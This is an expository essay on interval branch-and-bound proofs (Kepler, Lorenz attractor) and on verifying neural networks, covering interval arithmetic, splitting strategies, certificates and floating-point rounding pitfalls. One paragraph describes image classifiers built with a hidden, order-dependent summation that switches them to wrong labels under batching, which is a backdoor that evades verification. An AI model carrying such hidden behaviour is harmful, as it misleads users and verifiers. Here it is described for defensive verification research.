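# Interval branch-and-bound in computer-assisted proofs, and what it suggests for neural network verification

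## Proving a statement box by box: the background

Interval branch-and-bound lets a computer prove that an inequality holds at every point of a region. The program computes a range that must contain every value a function takes on the region. If that range settles the inequality, the program stops; otherwise, it cuts the region into smaller pieces and tries again on each. The term "branch-and-bound" comes from optimisation, where a program minimises a function by discarding any piece whose lower bound lies above a value it has already found.

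Two well-known mathematical proofs depend on cutting regions up in this way. The first is of the Kepler conjecture, stated in 1611, which is that no packing of equal balls in space is denser than the face-centred cubic packing, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe a proof that depends on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, each in at most six variables. The second proof concerns three differential equations that Edward Lorenz introduced in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere. Simulations suggested that almost every solution ends up on an intricate set, the Lorenz attractor, where nearby solutions quickly drift apart. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that the attractor exists.

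Tucker's computation is a slightly unusual member of the family because it subdivides regions, as branch-and-bound does, but has no objective function to minimise. The program takes small rectangles of starting points, encloses everywhere the equations could carry them, and splits any rectangle that has grown too large.

Programs that try to prove properties of neural networks also split a problem into cases and bound each case. Starting with a function of one variable makes it easier to see what such a program does and what it would take to believe its answer.

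### Intervals, boxes and extensions

An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b. A box is a product of intervals, one for each variable: a rectangle for two variables, a brick for three. Interval arithmetic works with whole intervals in place of single numbers, and its rules come from asking which values the ordinary operation could give. If x lies somewhere in [a, b] and y somewhere in [c, d], then

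- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c];
- xy lies between the smallest and the largest of the products ac, ad, bc and bd.

Kearfott notes in *Interval Computations* that these ranges are exact for a single operation. Computers store most numbers only approximately, so implementations round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up (outward rounding) to ensure that the computed interval contains the exact one.

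Most formulas have several operations, so a program can work through them in order and replace each one with its interval version. The first step gives an interval that contains every value the first operation can take on the box. The second step starts from that interval, so its result contains every value the second operation can take, and so on. The final interval contains every value of the function on the box.

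An interval extension of f is any rule F that assigns to each box B an interval F(B) containing the range of f on B. The *natural* interval extension replaces each operation in the formula for f with its interval counterpart. Because F(B) contains the whole range, a few operations on endpoints bound f at all of the infinitely many points in B. Evaluating f at a million sample points would leave the points between them unchecked.

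### A worked example

The claim that x(1 − x) is below 0.3 for every x in [0, 1] is easy to prove with calculus, since the maximum is 1/4, at x = 1/2. That makes it a good test of the interval method, because we can see exactly where the method loses information.

On an interval [a, b] inside [0, 1], the factor x lies in [a, b] and the factor 1 − x lies in [1 − b, 1 − a]. Both factors are nonnegative, so their product is at most b(1 − a). On the whole of [0, 1] this gives 1, which is a correct but useless upper bound. So the program cuts the interval at its midpoint and computes the bound again on each half. The left half of the search runs as follows.

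| Interval | Upper bound b(1 − a) | Below 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | no, bisect |
| [0, 1/2] | 1/2 | no, bisect |
| [0, 1/4] | 1/4 | yes |
| [1/4, 1/2] | 3/8 = 0.375 | no, bisect |
| [1/4, 3/8] | 9/32 ≈ 0.281 | yes |
| [3/8, 1/2] | 5/16 ≈ 0.313 | no, bisect |
| [3/8, 7/16] | 35/128 ≈ 0.273 | yes |
| [7/16, 1/2] | 9/32 ≈ 0.281 | yes |

Replacing x by 1 − x only swaps the two factors, so the check also succeeds on the mirror-image intervals [1/2, 9/16], [9/16, 5/8], [5/8, 3/4] and [3/4, 1]. The eight intervals together cover [0, 1], and none has a bound above 9/32. Therefore x(1 − x) is at most 9/32, which is less than 0.3, for every x in [0, 1]. A reader can check the whole proof by hand.

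The subdivision tree records the cuts. Its root is [0, 1]. Each of the seven intervals on which the bound failed has its two halves as children, and the eight intervals on which the bound succeeded are the leaves, so the tree has fifteen nodes. The leaves are small near 1/2, where the function comes closest to 0.3, and large near the ends, where the margin is larger.

### Why the bounds overshoot

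The function never exceeds 1/4, but the first bound was 1. To reach 1, the first factor would need x = 1 and the second would need x = 0. Interval multiplication uses only the two factors' intervals, not the fact that both depend on the same x, so it treats the factors as independent and allows every combination of their values. This is usually called the dependency problem. *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020) gives another small example, x² − 2x on [1, 4], where the natural extension yields [−7, 14] but the true range is [−1, 8].

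The computed interval may be too wide, but it never leaves out a value that the function takes. The extra width therefore can't make a false claim look true, though it does require extra cuts.

Cutting works because the overshoot shrinks with the interval. On an interval of width w that ends at 1/2, the bound b(1 − a) equals 1/4 + w/2, which is below 0.3 only when w is less than 0.1. So the test fails on [3/8, 1/2], which has width 1/8, and succeeds on [7/16, 1/2], which has width 1/16. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) gives the general result that, in exact arithmetic, the natural interval extension converges to the true range as the width of the box goes to zero.

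Rewriting the formula can help as much as cutting. If a function is continuous on the box and each variable occurs only once in its formula, the natural extension gives the exact range. For example, x(1 − x) equals 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², where x occurs once. On [0, 1] the square lies in [0, 1/4], so the upper bound is exactly 1/4 and the proof needs no cuts.

The mean value form is a middle way. It takes the function's value at the midpoint and adds the range of its derivative times the distance from the midpoint. Kearfott works this out for x(x − 1), the same function with its sign reversed. For x(1 − x), it gives an upper bound of 0.75 on the whole interval, a modest improvement on 1. The improvement is larger after bisection. Four intervals of width 1/4 are enough for the proof, with upper bounds of about 0.234 on the outer two and 0.297 on the inner two.

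So the same true statement takes eight leaves, four or one, depending on how the formula is written. No known method finds the best form quickly in every case, because computing the tightest possible interval extension is NP-hard even for polynomials in several variables, according to *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017). In practice, people choose a reasonably good formula and let the program split the boxes.

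### The network verification problem

A ReLU network passes a list of numbers through layers of units. Each unit in the inner layers computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0). A ReLU is in its active phase when its input is at least zero, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is in its inactive phase and outputs zero. The units in the last layer output their sums without applying a ReLU.

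The verification problem is to determine whether every input in a given region leads such a network to an output with a given property. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input does. The standard example is local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a change to a single pixel. To rule out errors from small disturbances to a given image, one takes the region to be all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. This region is a box, with one interval for each pixel. The property is that the correct label keeps the highest score.

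In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) state the problem as showing that g(x, N(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in a box, where N is the network and g measures by how much the output satisfies the property. For robustness, g can be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label, with one condition for each rival. The one-variable example above has a similar form, with g = 0.3 − x(1 − x).

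Some researchers ask the question the other way round. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ask whether any input in the region produces a bad output. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, and the property holds.

### Splitting inputs and splitting activations

Input splitting follows nearly the same scheme as the worked example. The verifier starts with a list containing only the full region. It takes a box from the list and computes lower and upper bounds on g over that box, for instance by interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic handles a ReLU easily because the ReLU maps [a, b] to [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)]. If the lower bound is at least zero, the box is finished. If the upper bound is below zero, every point of the box is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in two, typically across its longest side,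 and puts both halves on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds on the whole region.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the input dimension, which rules the method out for most image classifiers. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, halving every side of the input box once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

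Activation splitting divides the problem by the behaviour of a hidden unit rather than by input coordinates. The verifier picks a ReLU that could be in either phase within the region and treats the two phases as separate cases. The two cases cover every possible input to that ReLU, so a proof for both is a proof for the original problem (*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) and the check is easy. But with N units, there are up to 2^N combinations of phases (*Learning to Split*, 2025). Verifiers therefore compute bounds as they go, skip any ReLU whose phase the bounds determine, and try to close a branch long before they have fixed every unit.

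A small network shows the difference. Its output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which equals |x₁ − x₂|, and both inputs range over [0, 1]. The claim is that the output stays below 1.2. Interval arithmetic on the full square allows each unit to reach 1, so it gives an upper bound of 2.

Input splitting first halves the range of the first input, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on both rectangles, still too high. Halving the range of the second input then gives a bound of exactly 1 on each of the four small squares, so the proof has four leaves. Activation splitting needs only two cases. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the first unit is active and the second outputs zero, so the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with the roles exchanged. The two cases cover triangles on either side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which no finite set of boxes can follow exactly.

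In the active case, the verifier can conclude that the second unit outputs zero only by using the inequality x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which the split introduced. Plain interval arithmetic ignores that inequality, so it still allows the second unit to reach 1 and gives a bound of 2 again. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same weakness in the faster bounding methods that verifiers use. These methods bound each neuron separately, so a naive split may not tighten any bounds. β-CROWN fixes this by including the split conditions in the bound computation. Other verifiers, including the one that Isac and colleagues build on, pass the conditions to a linear programming solver, a program that decides whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. A leaf of an activation-splitting tree therefore generally requires an argument about linear inequalities, while a leaf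 of an input-splitting tree may need only a pair of endpoints for each input.

One tree can mix both kinds of cut, since Akinwande and colleagues' general definition pairs a subset of the inputs with a set of fixed activation phases in each subproblem. The next cut is chosen heuristically. A good choice can save a great deal of time, and a bad one makes the tree larger but doesn't make any leaf less valid.

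### Trusting a program and checking its output

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can in principle settle every query, with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. Interval arithmetic applied once to the full region is sound but incomplete, because the bounds may be too wide to settle the query. Adding branching makes the method complete, or close to it.

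These words describe algorithms, not the implementations people run. Isac and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the implementations. Even the best verifiers may contain programming errors, and they normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can invalidate a bound that is correct on paper. A user who gets only the answer "verified" has to trust the whole program.

Computer scientists have a general remedy for this. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that a program should output a certificate with each answer. The certificate is data that lets someone confirm that answer without repeating the search. A separate, much simpler program, the checker, reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it.

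Their first example is deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no. A certifying program also outputs the colouring if the answer is yes, or a cycle with an odd number of edges, around which two colours cannot alternate, if the answer is no. The user only needs to see why such a cycle rules out a colouring, not why every graph that cannot be coloured this way contains one.

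For the claim about x(1 − x), the list of eight intervals is a certificate. A checker confirms that the first interval starts at 0, that each later one starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at 1. It then computes b(1 − a) for each interval and checks that the result is below 3/10, which takes only whole-number arithmetic (9/32 is below 3/10 because 90 is below 96). The list leaves out the seven failed attempts, which the checker doesn't need.

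Checking for gaps between the intervals matters as much as checking the bounds. For example, x(1 − x) reaches 0.25 at x = 0.5, so the claim that it stays below 0.24 is false. A list of very short intervals that stops at 0.39 and resumes at 0.61 could still pass every bound test, because it omits all the points where the claim fails.

A counterexample for a neural network is its own certificate, because anyone can run the input through the network and look at the output. Certifying that no counterexample exists is harder. Isac and colleagues do this with a tree that replicates the verifier's search, and their checker has to confirm that every split covers all cases and that every leaf is impossible.

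If a checker accepts a certificate, the user can rely on the answer even if the program that found it has many bugs. If the checker rejects it, the user can't tell whether the answer is false or only the supporting data is wrong. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, explains that only the checker needs careful examination. The checker may be simple enough to prove correct, which is impractical for most real-world programs.

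The trusted code base, meaning all the software and hardware that must be correct for the conclusion to hold, still needs examining. For a verifier without certificates, it includes the search, the bounding code, the numerical libraries, the compiler and the processor. Certificates remove the search from this list. *Whiel* (2026), a system that proves or refutes statements about programs, shows how small the remainder can get. It turns its results into files for Lean, a proof assistant in which every theorem must follow by a small set of logical rules. A certified result then requires no trust in the search algorithm, the automatic prover that Whiel calls on, or the code that writes the certificate. Lean's kernel, which applies the logical rules, and the machine it runs on still have to be correct. A person also has to read the final theorem and confirm that it states the intended property.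 For a neural network, that includes confirming that the weights in the theorem are those of the network in use.

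## When a finite subdivision counts as a proof: the theory and its conditions

The eight intervals in the worked example prove a claim about infinitely many points because together they cover the whole domain, and the bounds computed on each interval contain every value the function takes there. Both facts are easy to prove in exact arithmetic. But a processor rounds almost every result, so the proof must also cover the rounded computation, and most of the conditions come from this requirement.

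### From one operation to a whole region

The inclusion property concerns a single operation. If x lies in the interval X and y in the interval Y, then x + y lies in X + Y, and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division (provided Y does not contain zero). The interval rules are defined to guarantee this.

The inclusion property extends to a whole formula by induction over its steps, each of which is a variable, a constant or an operation on earlier steps. Take any point x in the box B, and evaluate the formula both at x and in interval arithmetic over B. Each variable's value lies in its interval because x lies in B. Each constant lies in its interval as long as the interval is chosen to contain it. For an operation, the operands lie in their intervals by the induction hypothesis, so the inclusion property guarantees that the result lies in its interval too. The final step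 has value f(x) and interval F(B), so f(x) lies in F(B).

In a review of rigorous numerical methods, Rump (2010) calls this the inclusion principle; many authors call it the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic. Rump traces it to Sunaga's handwritten Japanese master's thesis, finished in February 1956, six years before Moore's doctoral thesis made interval arithmetic popular. The induction still works if a step returns a wider interval than necessary, so outward rounding does not invalidate it.

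A second induction goes up the subdivision tree. At a leaf B, the program has found that every number in F(B) is negative, so f is negative on B. At an inner node, the two children together cover the parent, so if f is negative on both children, it is negative on the parent. Repeating this step up to the root proves the inequality on the full region. Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, describe a tool that carries out such proofs inside the proof assistant HOL Light, and they call the step from children to parent "a trivial theorem".

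The children may overlap, but they must not leave a gap. A program therefore doesn't need the exact midpoint of [a, b]. If rounding gives it a slightly different m between a and b, then [a, m] and [m, b] still cover the interval, as long as both halves use the same m.

Practical programs add shortcuts, and each shortcut needs its own proof. If f never decreases in one variable on a box, its largest value lies on the upper face in that direction, so the program only has to check that face. If the face is in the interior of the region, a neighbouring box also contains it, but skipping the check for that reason can be unsound. Solovyev and Hales show this with −x² − 1 on [−1, 1]. The function never decreases on [−1, 0] and never increases on [0, 1], so its maximum on each half is at 0, which the other half also contains. If the program skips the check on both halves, it never evaluates the function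 at 0. The claim that −x² − 1 is negative is true, but the same reasoning would accept 1/2 − x² < 0, which is false at 0. Their program avoids this by counting a function as decreasing only where its derivative is strictly negative. That test fails on [0, 1] because the derivative is zero at 0.

### Why bisection ends when the inequality is strict

Soundness does not guarantee that the program finishes. To analyze termination, suppose that f is continuous and strictly negative on a closed box D, and that F converges, meaning that F(B) shrinks to the single value f(x) as B shrinks to the point x.

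Solovyev and Hales first show that a finite proof exists. Because f(x) is negative and F converges, every point x of D has a small box around it on which the upper bound is negative. D is closed and bounded, hence compact, so finitely many of these boxes cover it.

To show that bisection finds such a cover, suppose it ran forever. Then at least one half of D would need infinitely many further cuts, as would at least one half of that half, and so on. This gives a nested sequence of boxes on which the bound always fails. If the program always cuts the longest side, the boxes shrink to a single point p in D. But f(p) is negative, so by convergence the bound must succeed once the boxes around p are small enough, which is a contradiction. The cutting rule matters because a program that kept cutting the same side would produce ever thinner slices that never shrink to a point.

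The margin determines how long the program takes. If f is at most −δ on D and the bound overshoots by at most C times the box width, then every box narrower than δ/C passes. For x(1 − x) < 0.3 the margin is 0.05, and the overshoot on an interval of width w is at most w/2 + w²/4 (the value for an interval centred at 1/2), so every interval of width 1/16 passes. Sixteen equal intervals are therefore enough, though the adaptive search needed only eight. In n variables the number of equal boxes grows like (C/δ)ⁿ, so halving the margin can multiply the work by up to 64 in six variables, the most that any of the Kepler inequalities has.

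The argument fails if the function equals its bound at some point. For example, x(1 − x) ≤ 1/4 holds on [0, 1], with equality at 1/2. On any interval [a, b] of positive width that contains 1/2, b and 1 − a are both at least 1/2 and at least one is greater, so the computed upper bound b(1 − a) exceeds 1/4. An interval containing 1/2 therefore remains undecided however many times the program subdivides, even in exact arithmetic.

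Rewriting the function as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², as before, proves this sharp inequality. Calculus also works: the second derivative of x(1 − x) is −2 everywhere and the first derivative is zero at 1/2, so the function peaks there, and one exact evaluation gives 1/4. Both arguments need an exact fact about the point where the function reaches 1/4. Rump explains why with the general principle that verification methods solve well-posed problems, those whose solution changes continuously with the data. For example, a method based on error bounds can prove that a matrix is invertible but not that it is singular, because every singular matrix has invertible matrices arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adding any positive constant to x(1 − x), however small, makes the claim about 1/4 false. The Kepler proof also has sharp inequalities, which a later section discusses.

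### Rounding outward

Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It represents every whole number up to 2⁵³ exactly, but only the even ones between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴. So 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. By default, processors round to the nearest representable number and break ties in favour of the one whose last stored binary digit is zero, here 2⁵³. Computing (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that doing the subtraction first, as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives the right answer.

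Repeating a calculation in higher precision does not reliably detect such errors. Rump gives a short expression in two variables for which single, double and extended precision all return about 1.1726 at a = 77617 and b = 33096. The true value is about −0.8274.

Directed rounding deals with the problem by fixing the direction of every error. Rounding down returns the largest representable number that is not above the exact result, and rounding up returns the smallest one that is not below it. An interval operation sets the processor to round down for the lower endpoint and up for the upper endpoint. In the example, the sum becomes [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains 1. If a result is too large for the format, the endpoint becomes infinite, but the interval is still valid.

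The rounded interval contains the exact interval, so the inclusion property still holds and both inductions remain valid. Termination is no longer always guaranteed. At a fixed precision, the bounds stop improving once rounding dominates the width of the box, so a true strict inequality with a very small margin can remain undecided. Solovyev and Hales list numerical instability and tiny undecided boxes as ways their search can fail. Such a failure leaves the inequality unproved but doesn't produce a false proof.

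Setting the rounding mode once for a whole program is not enough. An upper bound on c − xy needs a lower bound on xy, so the multiplication must round down and the subtraction must round up. Rump warns of this in a matrix test, where rounding upward throughout gives a valid upper bound for RA − I but not for I − RA.

All of this depends on the processor's arithmetic having an exact definition, which most computers lacked before the IEEE 754 standard of 1985. Rump illustrates the older arithmetic with a cheap pocket calculator that subtracts 999,999.93 from 1,000,000 and shows 0.1 instead of 0.07. IEEE 754 defines rounding to nearest, up, down and towards zero, and requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the correctly rounded result. Under the current version (IEEE, 2019), the input values, the sequence of operations and the destination formats uniquely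 determine every result that the standard covers. However, programming languages and libraries often do not specify that sequence.

A separate standard, IEEE 1788, defines interval arithmetic. *Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic* (Revol, 2017) explains that every variant the standard admits must satisfy a version of the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic. For most operations, an implementation must also return the narrowest interval its number format allows.

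The standard also deals with functions that are undefined on part of a box. Revol's example is √x − 1 on [−1, 4]. The standard's arithmetic ignores the negative inputs and returns [−1, 1], which lies inside the original interval. If the function were continuous on the whole interval, this would prove that some x satisfies √x − 1 = x, but no real x does. The standard therefore attaches a label, called a decoration, to each result to record whether the function was defined and continuous on the whole input. An inequality prover needs the same information, since a bound on √x does not apply where √x is undefined.

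The standard has not been widely adopted. Revol knew of only two compliant libraries in 2017, and the developers of both had left academia. The standard does not require any operation to be implemented in hardware. IEEE has listed it as inactive since March 2026 (IEEE, 2015), an administrative step for standards not revised in ten years. A simplified version from 2017 remains current.

### What the theorem leaves to the implementation

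The induction assumed that each constant lies in its interval. Decimal constants can break this assumption before any arithmetic starts, because numbers such as 0.1 and 0.3 have no finite binary expansion. The nearest double to 0.3 is slightly below 0.3, so in the worked example, any bound that passes the comparison with the stored number is also below 0.3. The nearest double to 0.1 is slightly above 0.1, so a bound could pass the same test and still exceed 0.1.

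Rump demonstrates the problem in INTLAB, Rump's interval toolbox for MATLAB. The command intval(0.1) creates an interval that does not contain 0.1, because MATLAB rounds the number before INTLAB receives it. The command intval('0.1') passes the number as text, so INTLAB can enclose the true value. C++ has the same problem. *Unified floating point rounding proposal* (Boehm, Davidson and Schultke, 2026) considers an upper bound on −0.1 − (x + y). Computing it requires rounding −0.1 up, but the compiler rounds an ordinary constant in the source code to the nearest double, which here lies below −0.1.

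Elementary functions such as sine and exponential are a second gap. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for arithmetic and square roots but covers further functions in an optional clause, as Michel (2025) noted on the Boost C++ mailing list. The manual of the GCC compiler describes the accuracy of the C mathematical functions as "unknown". Rump believes that today's libraries are accurate to at least the second-to-last bit, but rules out using them as they stand because nobody has proved that accuracy.

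Changing the rounding mode doesn't help with these functions. *Deprecate and Replace Fenv Rounding Modes* (Boehm, 2025) reports that their behaviour in non-default modes is inconsistent and hard to predict. Interval libraries therefore supply their own versions. One method uses a polynomial with a proved remainder. For example, sin x lies in x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! + (x⁷/7!)·[−1, 1], an expression that uses only basic arithmetic. A ReLU network avoids the issue because max(x, 0) involves no rounding.

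Compilers can undo directed rounding even when the source code is correct. The best-documented case is a GCC bug report, *Optimization generates incorrect code with -frounding-math option (#pragma STDC FENV_ACCESS not implemented)* (2008). The program divides x by y in the downward mode, switches to the upward mode and divides again, but the compiler computes the division only once and uses the result for both endpoints. A later comment gives an example with 1/0.2. The stored value of 0.2 is slightly too large, so the exact quotient is just under 5, and the correct upper bound is 5. The optimised program prints 4.999999999999999 for both bounds. This upper bound is below the true quotient, so any proof that relies on it is invalid.

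GCC's developers have long known about the bug. C's FENV_ACCESS directive tells a compiler that the rounding mode may change, but GCC does not implement it, according to its *Floating Point* manual page. The compiler option -frounding-math, which is intended for such code, did not prevent the merged division either. About a decade after the first report, one developer wrote in the thread that a complete solution was "not even on a drawing board". Users work around the problem by inserting barriers that hide a variable's value from the optimiser. The Intel compiler gave the correct bounds on the same example. *IEEE_SET_ROUNDING_MODE ineffective with common subexpression elimination* (Koenig, 2023) reports the same fault in GCC's Fortran compiler.

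Boehm concludes that rounding modes in C++ are "largely unusable" and proposes operations that each name their rounding direction, so that an optimiser cannot treat operations that round differently as the same. The 2026 proposal by Boehm and colleagues targets C++29.

The order of summation is a different kind of condition. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers with a hidden part that adds fixed numbers, chosen so that the rounded total depends on the order. The classifier works normally for some orders but switches to wrong labels for others. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a GPU, scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten with the same weights, because the library had changed the order of the additions.

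Rump shows that changing the order of additions need not invalidate an interval calculation, since a sum in which every addition rounds down is a valid lower bound in any order. The library must still use the rounding mode it is given, which some hardware does not support. Rump mentions Cell processors, which only round towards zero. The rounding in every operation must also move the final result in the intended direction, so a matrix routine that uses subtractions to save multiplications would invalidate the bound.

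A more serious difficulty is that the resulting interval can miss the number a machine actually computes. Suppose the sum consists of 512 ones, followed by 2⁵³ and then −2⁵³. Interval arithmetic in that order makes no rounding error and returns exactly [512, 512]. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones loses each of them to rounding, so it ends with 0 after adding −2⁵³. The interval contains the exact sum, as the theorem guarantees, but not this machine's result. Szász and colleagues prove that such a mismatch exists for every fixed rounding mode if the machine may add in any order. This doesn't matter for theorems about the Lorenz equations or sphere packings, which concern real numbers. But a user of a neural network cares about what the deployed program does, and mismatches of this kind are one reason verifiers have given wrong answers.

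### Three ways to control rounding, and their costs

Machine numbers with outward rounding are the standard choice. Tucker used them for the Lorenz proof, in C++ programs built on the PROFIL/BIAS interval library. The naive method is slow because each interval multiplication has to check the signs of its operands and switch the rounding mode. In measurements Rump reports, multiplying two interval matrices this way took 110 to 145 times as long as multiplying ordinary ones. Storing each interval as a midpoint and a radius cuts the factor to between four and six, because the work becomes four ordinary matrix products. The resulting intervals can be wider, however. For example, [1, 3] · [5, 9] comes out as [1, 27], while the exact range is [5, 27]. With either method, the user has to trust the processor, the library and the compiler's treatment of rounding modes.

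Explicit error terms make it possible to leave the processor in its default mode. For a sum of n doubles x₁, …, xₙ, Rump gives the bound

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) and u = 2⁻⁵³.

The formula holds for any order of addition, so it suits GPUs and parallel libraries. For (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, the computed value is 0 and the error term is slightly more than 4. The interval, roughly [−4, 4], contains the exact value, 1, but is four times as wide as [0, 2]. The formula assumes the largest possible rounding error at every step. A program must also round safely when it evaluates the error term.

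A finer technique, due to Knuth, recovers the digits lost to rounding. It uses six ordinary floating-point operations to compute both the rounded sum and the exact error, which for 2⁵³ + 1 are 2⁵³ and 1. This works only if the compiler doesn't simplify the operations algebraically, because that would reduce the error to zero.

With error terms, the proof relies on a mathematical analysis of the code instead of on the rounding mode. Brunie, de Dinechin and colleagues, in *Verifying Floating-Point Algorithms*, warn that such pen-and-paper proofs can lead to subtle bugs, because floating-point arithmetic has many special cases and authors concentrate on the main ones. One special case is underflow, where a result is too close to zero for the format, and Rump's simplest error bound for products excludes it. The analysis must also assume the right precision. According to the C FP group's *Annex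 F floating-point environment updates* (2026), the original IEEE 754 allowed hardware that delivers results only in a wider format. Rounding such a result a second time can make the error slightly exceed the bound set by u.

Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding. It gives 1 for the running example, and it was enough to compare 9/32 with 3/10 in the earlier certificate. But numerators and denominators can grow with every multiplication, and square roots and sines are generally irrational, so they still need enclosures. Software floating-point arithmetic keeps numbers short by rounding them using only integer operations, so it doesn't depend on the hardware's rounding mode. The program can also choose the precision, which helps when a margin is too small for doubles. The arithmetic code then becomes part of the trusted code base.

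Solovyev and Hales go further and run software floating-point arithmetic inside HOL Light, where each operation produces a theorem that its result bounds the exact one from above or below. What remains to trust is mainly the proof assistant's logical core and the machine under it. They estimated that this was about 3,000 times slower than the corresponding C++ program. For all the nonlinear inequalities in Flyspeck, the project to formalise the Kepler proof, they expected more than four years on one computer, against about nine hours for the C++ version. (The estimates are rough: 3,000 times nine hours is closer to three years.)

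The search itself can avoid this overhead, because the proof uses only the finished tree. Solovyev and Hales let an ordinary program choose the cuts and shortcuts and record them in a certificate. HOL Light then redoes the arithmetic for the recorded steps.

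## Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists

Lorenz's equations give the velocity of a point (x₁, x₂, x₃) moving through space:

- x₁′ = −σx₁ + σx₂
- x₂′ = ρx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃
- x₃′ = −βx₃ + x₁x₂

At the classical parameter values σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28, the flow shrinks every volume by a factor of almost a million per unit of time, so the set on which solutions settle must have zero volume. In simulations, solutions spiral around two points at height x₃ = 27, switching between them in a pattern that never seems to repeat.

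Because it was so hard to prove anything about this set directly from the equations, Guckenheimer and Williams constructed a "geometric model", a flow defined to have the features seen in simulations, and proved that it behaves chaotically. Whether Lorenz's own equations behave like the model remained an open question, which Stephen Smale in 1998 made the fourteenth of his 18 problems for the next century. Several computer-assisted proofs in the 1990s established chaotic motion in the Lorenz system, but Tucker points out that they dealt with sets that do not attract nearby solutions. A randomly chosen starting point therefore has no chance of following the trajectories they covered.

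Tucker proved that the Lorenz equations have a robust strange attractor at the classical parameter values. A set is *attracting* if every solution that starts close enough to it converges to it. It is an *attractor* if it also contains a single orbit that comes arbitrarily close to all of its points, which excludes sets where most solutions converge to a smaller part. An attractor is *strange* if almost every pair of different starting points eventually separates by at least some fixed distance, however close together they began. It is *robust* if these properties persist under small changes in the parameters. Tucker also proved that the attractor carries a unique SRB measure, a probability distribution that gives the long-run average of any continuous quantity for almost every starting point in the basin.

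### Three facts about a map of the plane

Tucker first changes coordinates so that the linear part of the equations becomes diagonal. With rounded coefficients, the system is then

- x₁′ = 11.8x₁ − 0.29(x₁ + x₂)x₃
- x₂′ = −22.8x₂ + 0.29(x₁ + x₂)x₃
- x₃′ = −2.67x₃ + (x₁ + x₂)(2.2x₁ − 1.3x₂)

The height x₃ is the same in both versions. Near the origin, the products are negligible, so x₁ grows at rate 11.8 while the other two coordinates shrink.

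The next step replaces the flow in space with a map of the plane x₃ = 27. A solution that passes down through this plane loops around and comes down through it again, unless it crosses on a certain curve Γ, where solutions approach the origin and never return. The return map R takes each crossing point to the next. Applying R repeatedly follows a solution from loop to loop, so a statement about the flow becomes a statement about a map in two variables.

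The computer had to establish three facts about R:

- **Trapping region.** There is a closed region N in the plane such that R maps every point of N outside Γ back into N.
- **Invariant cones.** Each point x of N has a cone C(x), meaning a range of directions between two angles. The derivative of R, which describes what R does to tiny displacements, carries every direction in C(x) into the cone at R(x).
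- **Expansion.** Under repeated application of R, displacements in the cones eventually grow exponentially.

A trapping region proves that an attracting set exists, but that set could be a single periodic orbit that every solution settles onto. The cones and the expansion exclude this possibility. Tucker (2013), in the lecture slides *The Lorenz attractor exists*, calls the three facts open conditions and "perfect for interval methods". They hold with some margin, as a strict inequality does, so slightly overestimated images can still prove them. Each cone is itself a kind of interval enclosure, a range of angles that contains the direction in which R stretches the attractor at a given point. The proof needs only this range, since nobody can compute the exact direction.

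The proof also requires a minimum amount of expansion. The flow's strong contraction and the cones together imply that curves called stable leaves fill N, and that points on the same leaf approach each other under R. Collapsing each leaf to a point reduces R to a function of one variable on an interval, with a jump where Γ was. A short segment of this interval grows as the function is applied repeatedly, but whenever it lands across the jump, the function cuts it in two and sends the pieces to opposite ends of the interval. If segments grew too slowly between cuts, the pieces could become shorter and shorter.

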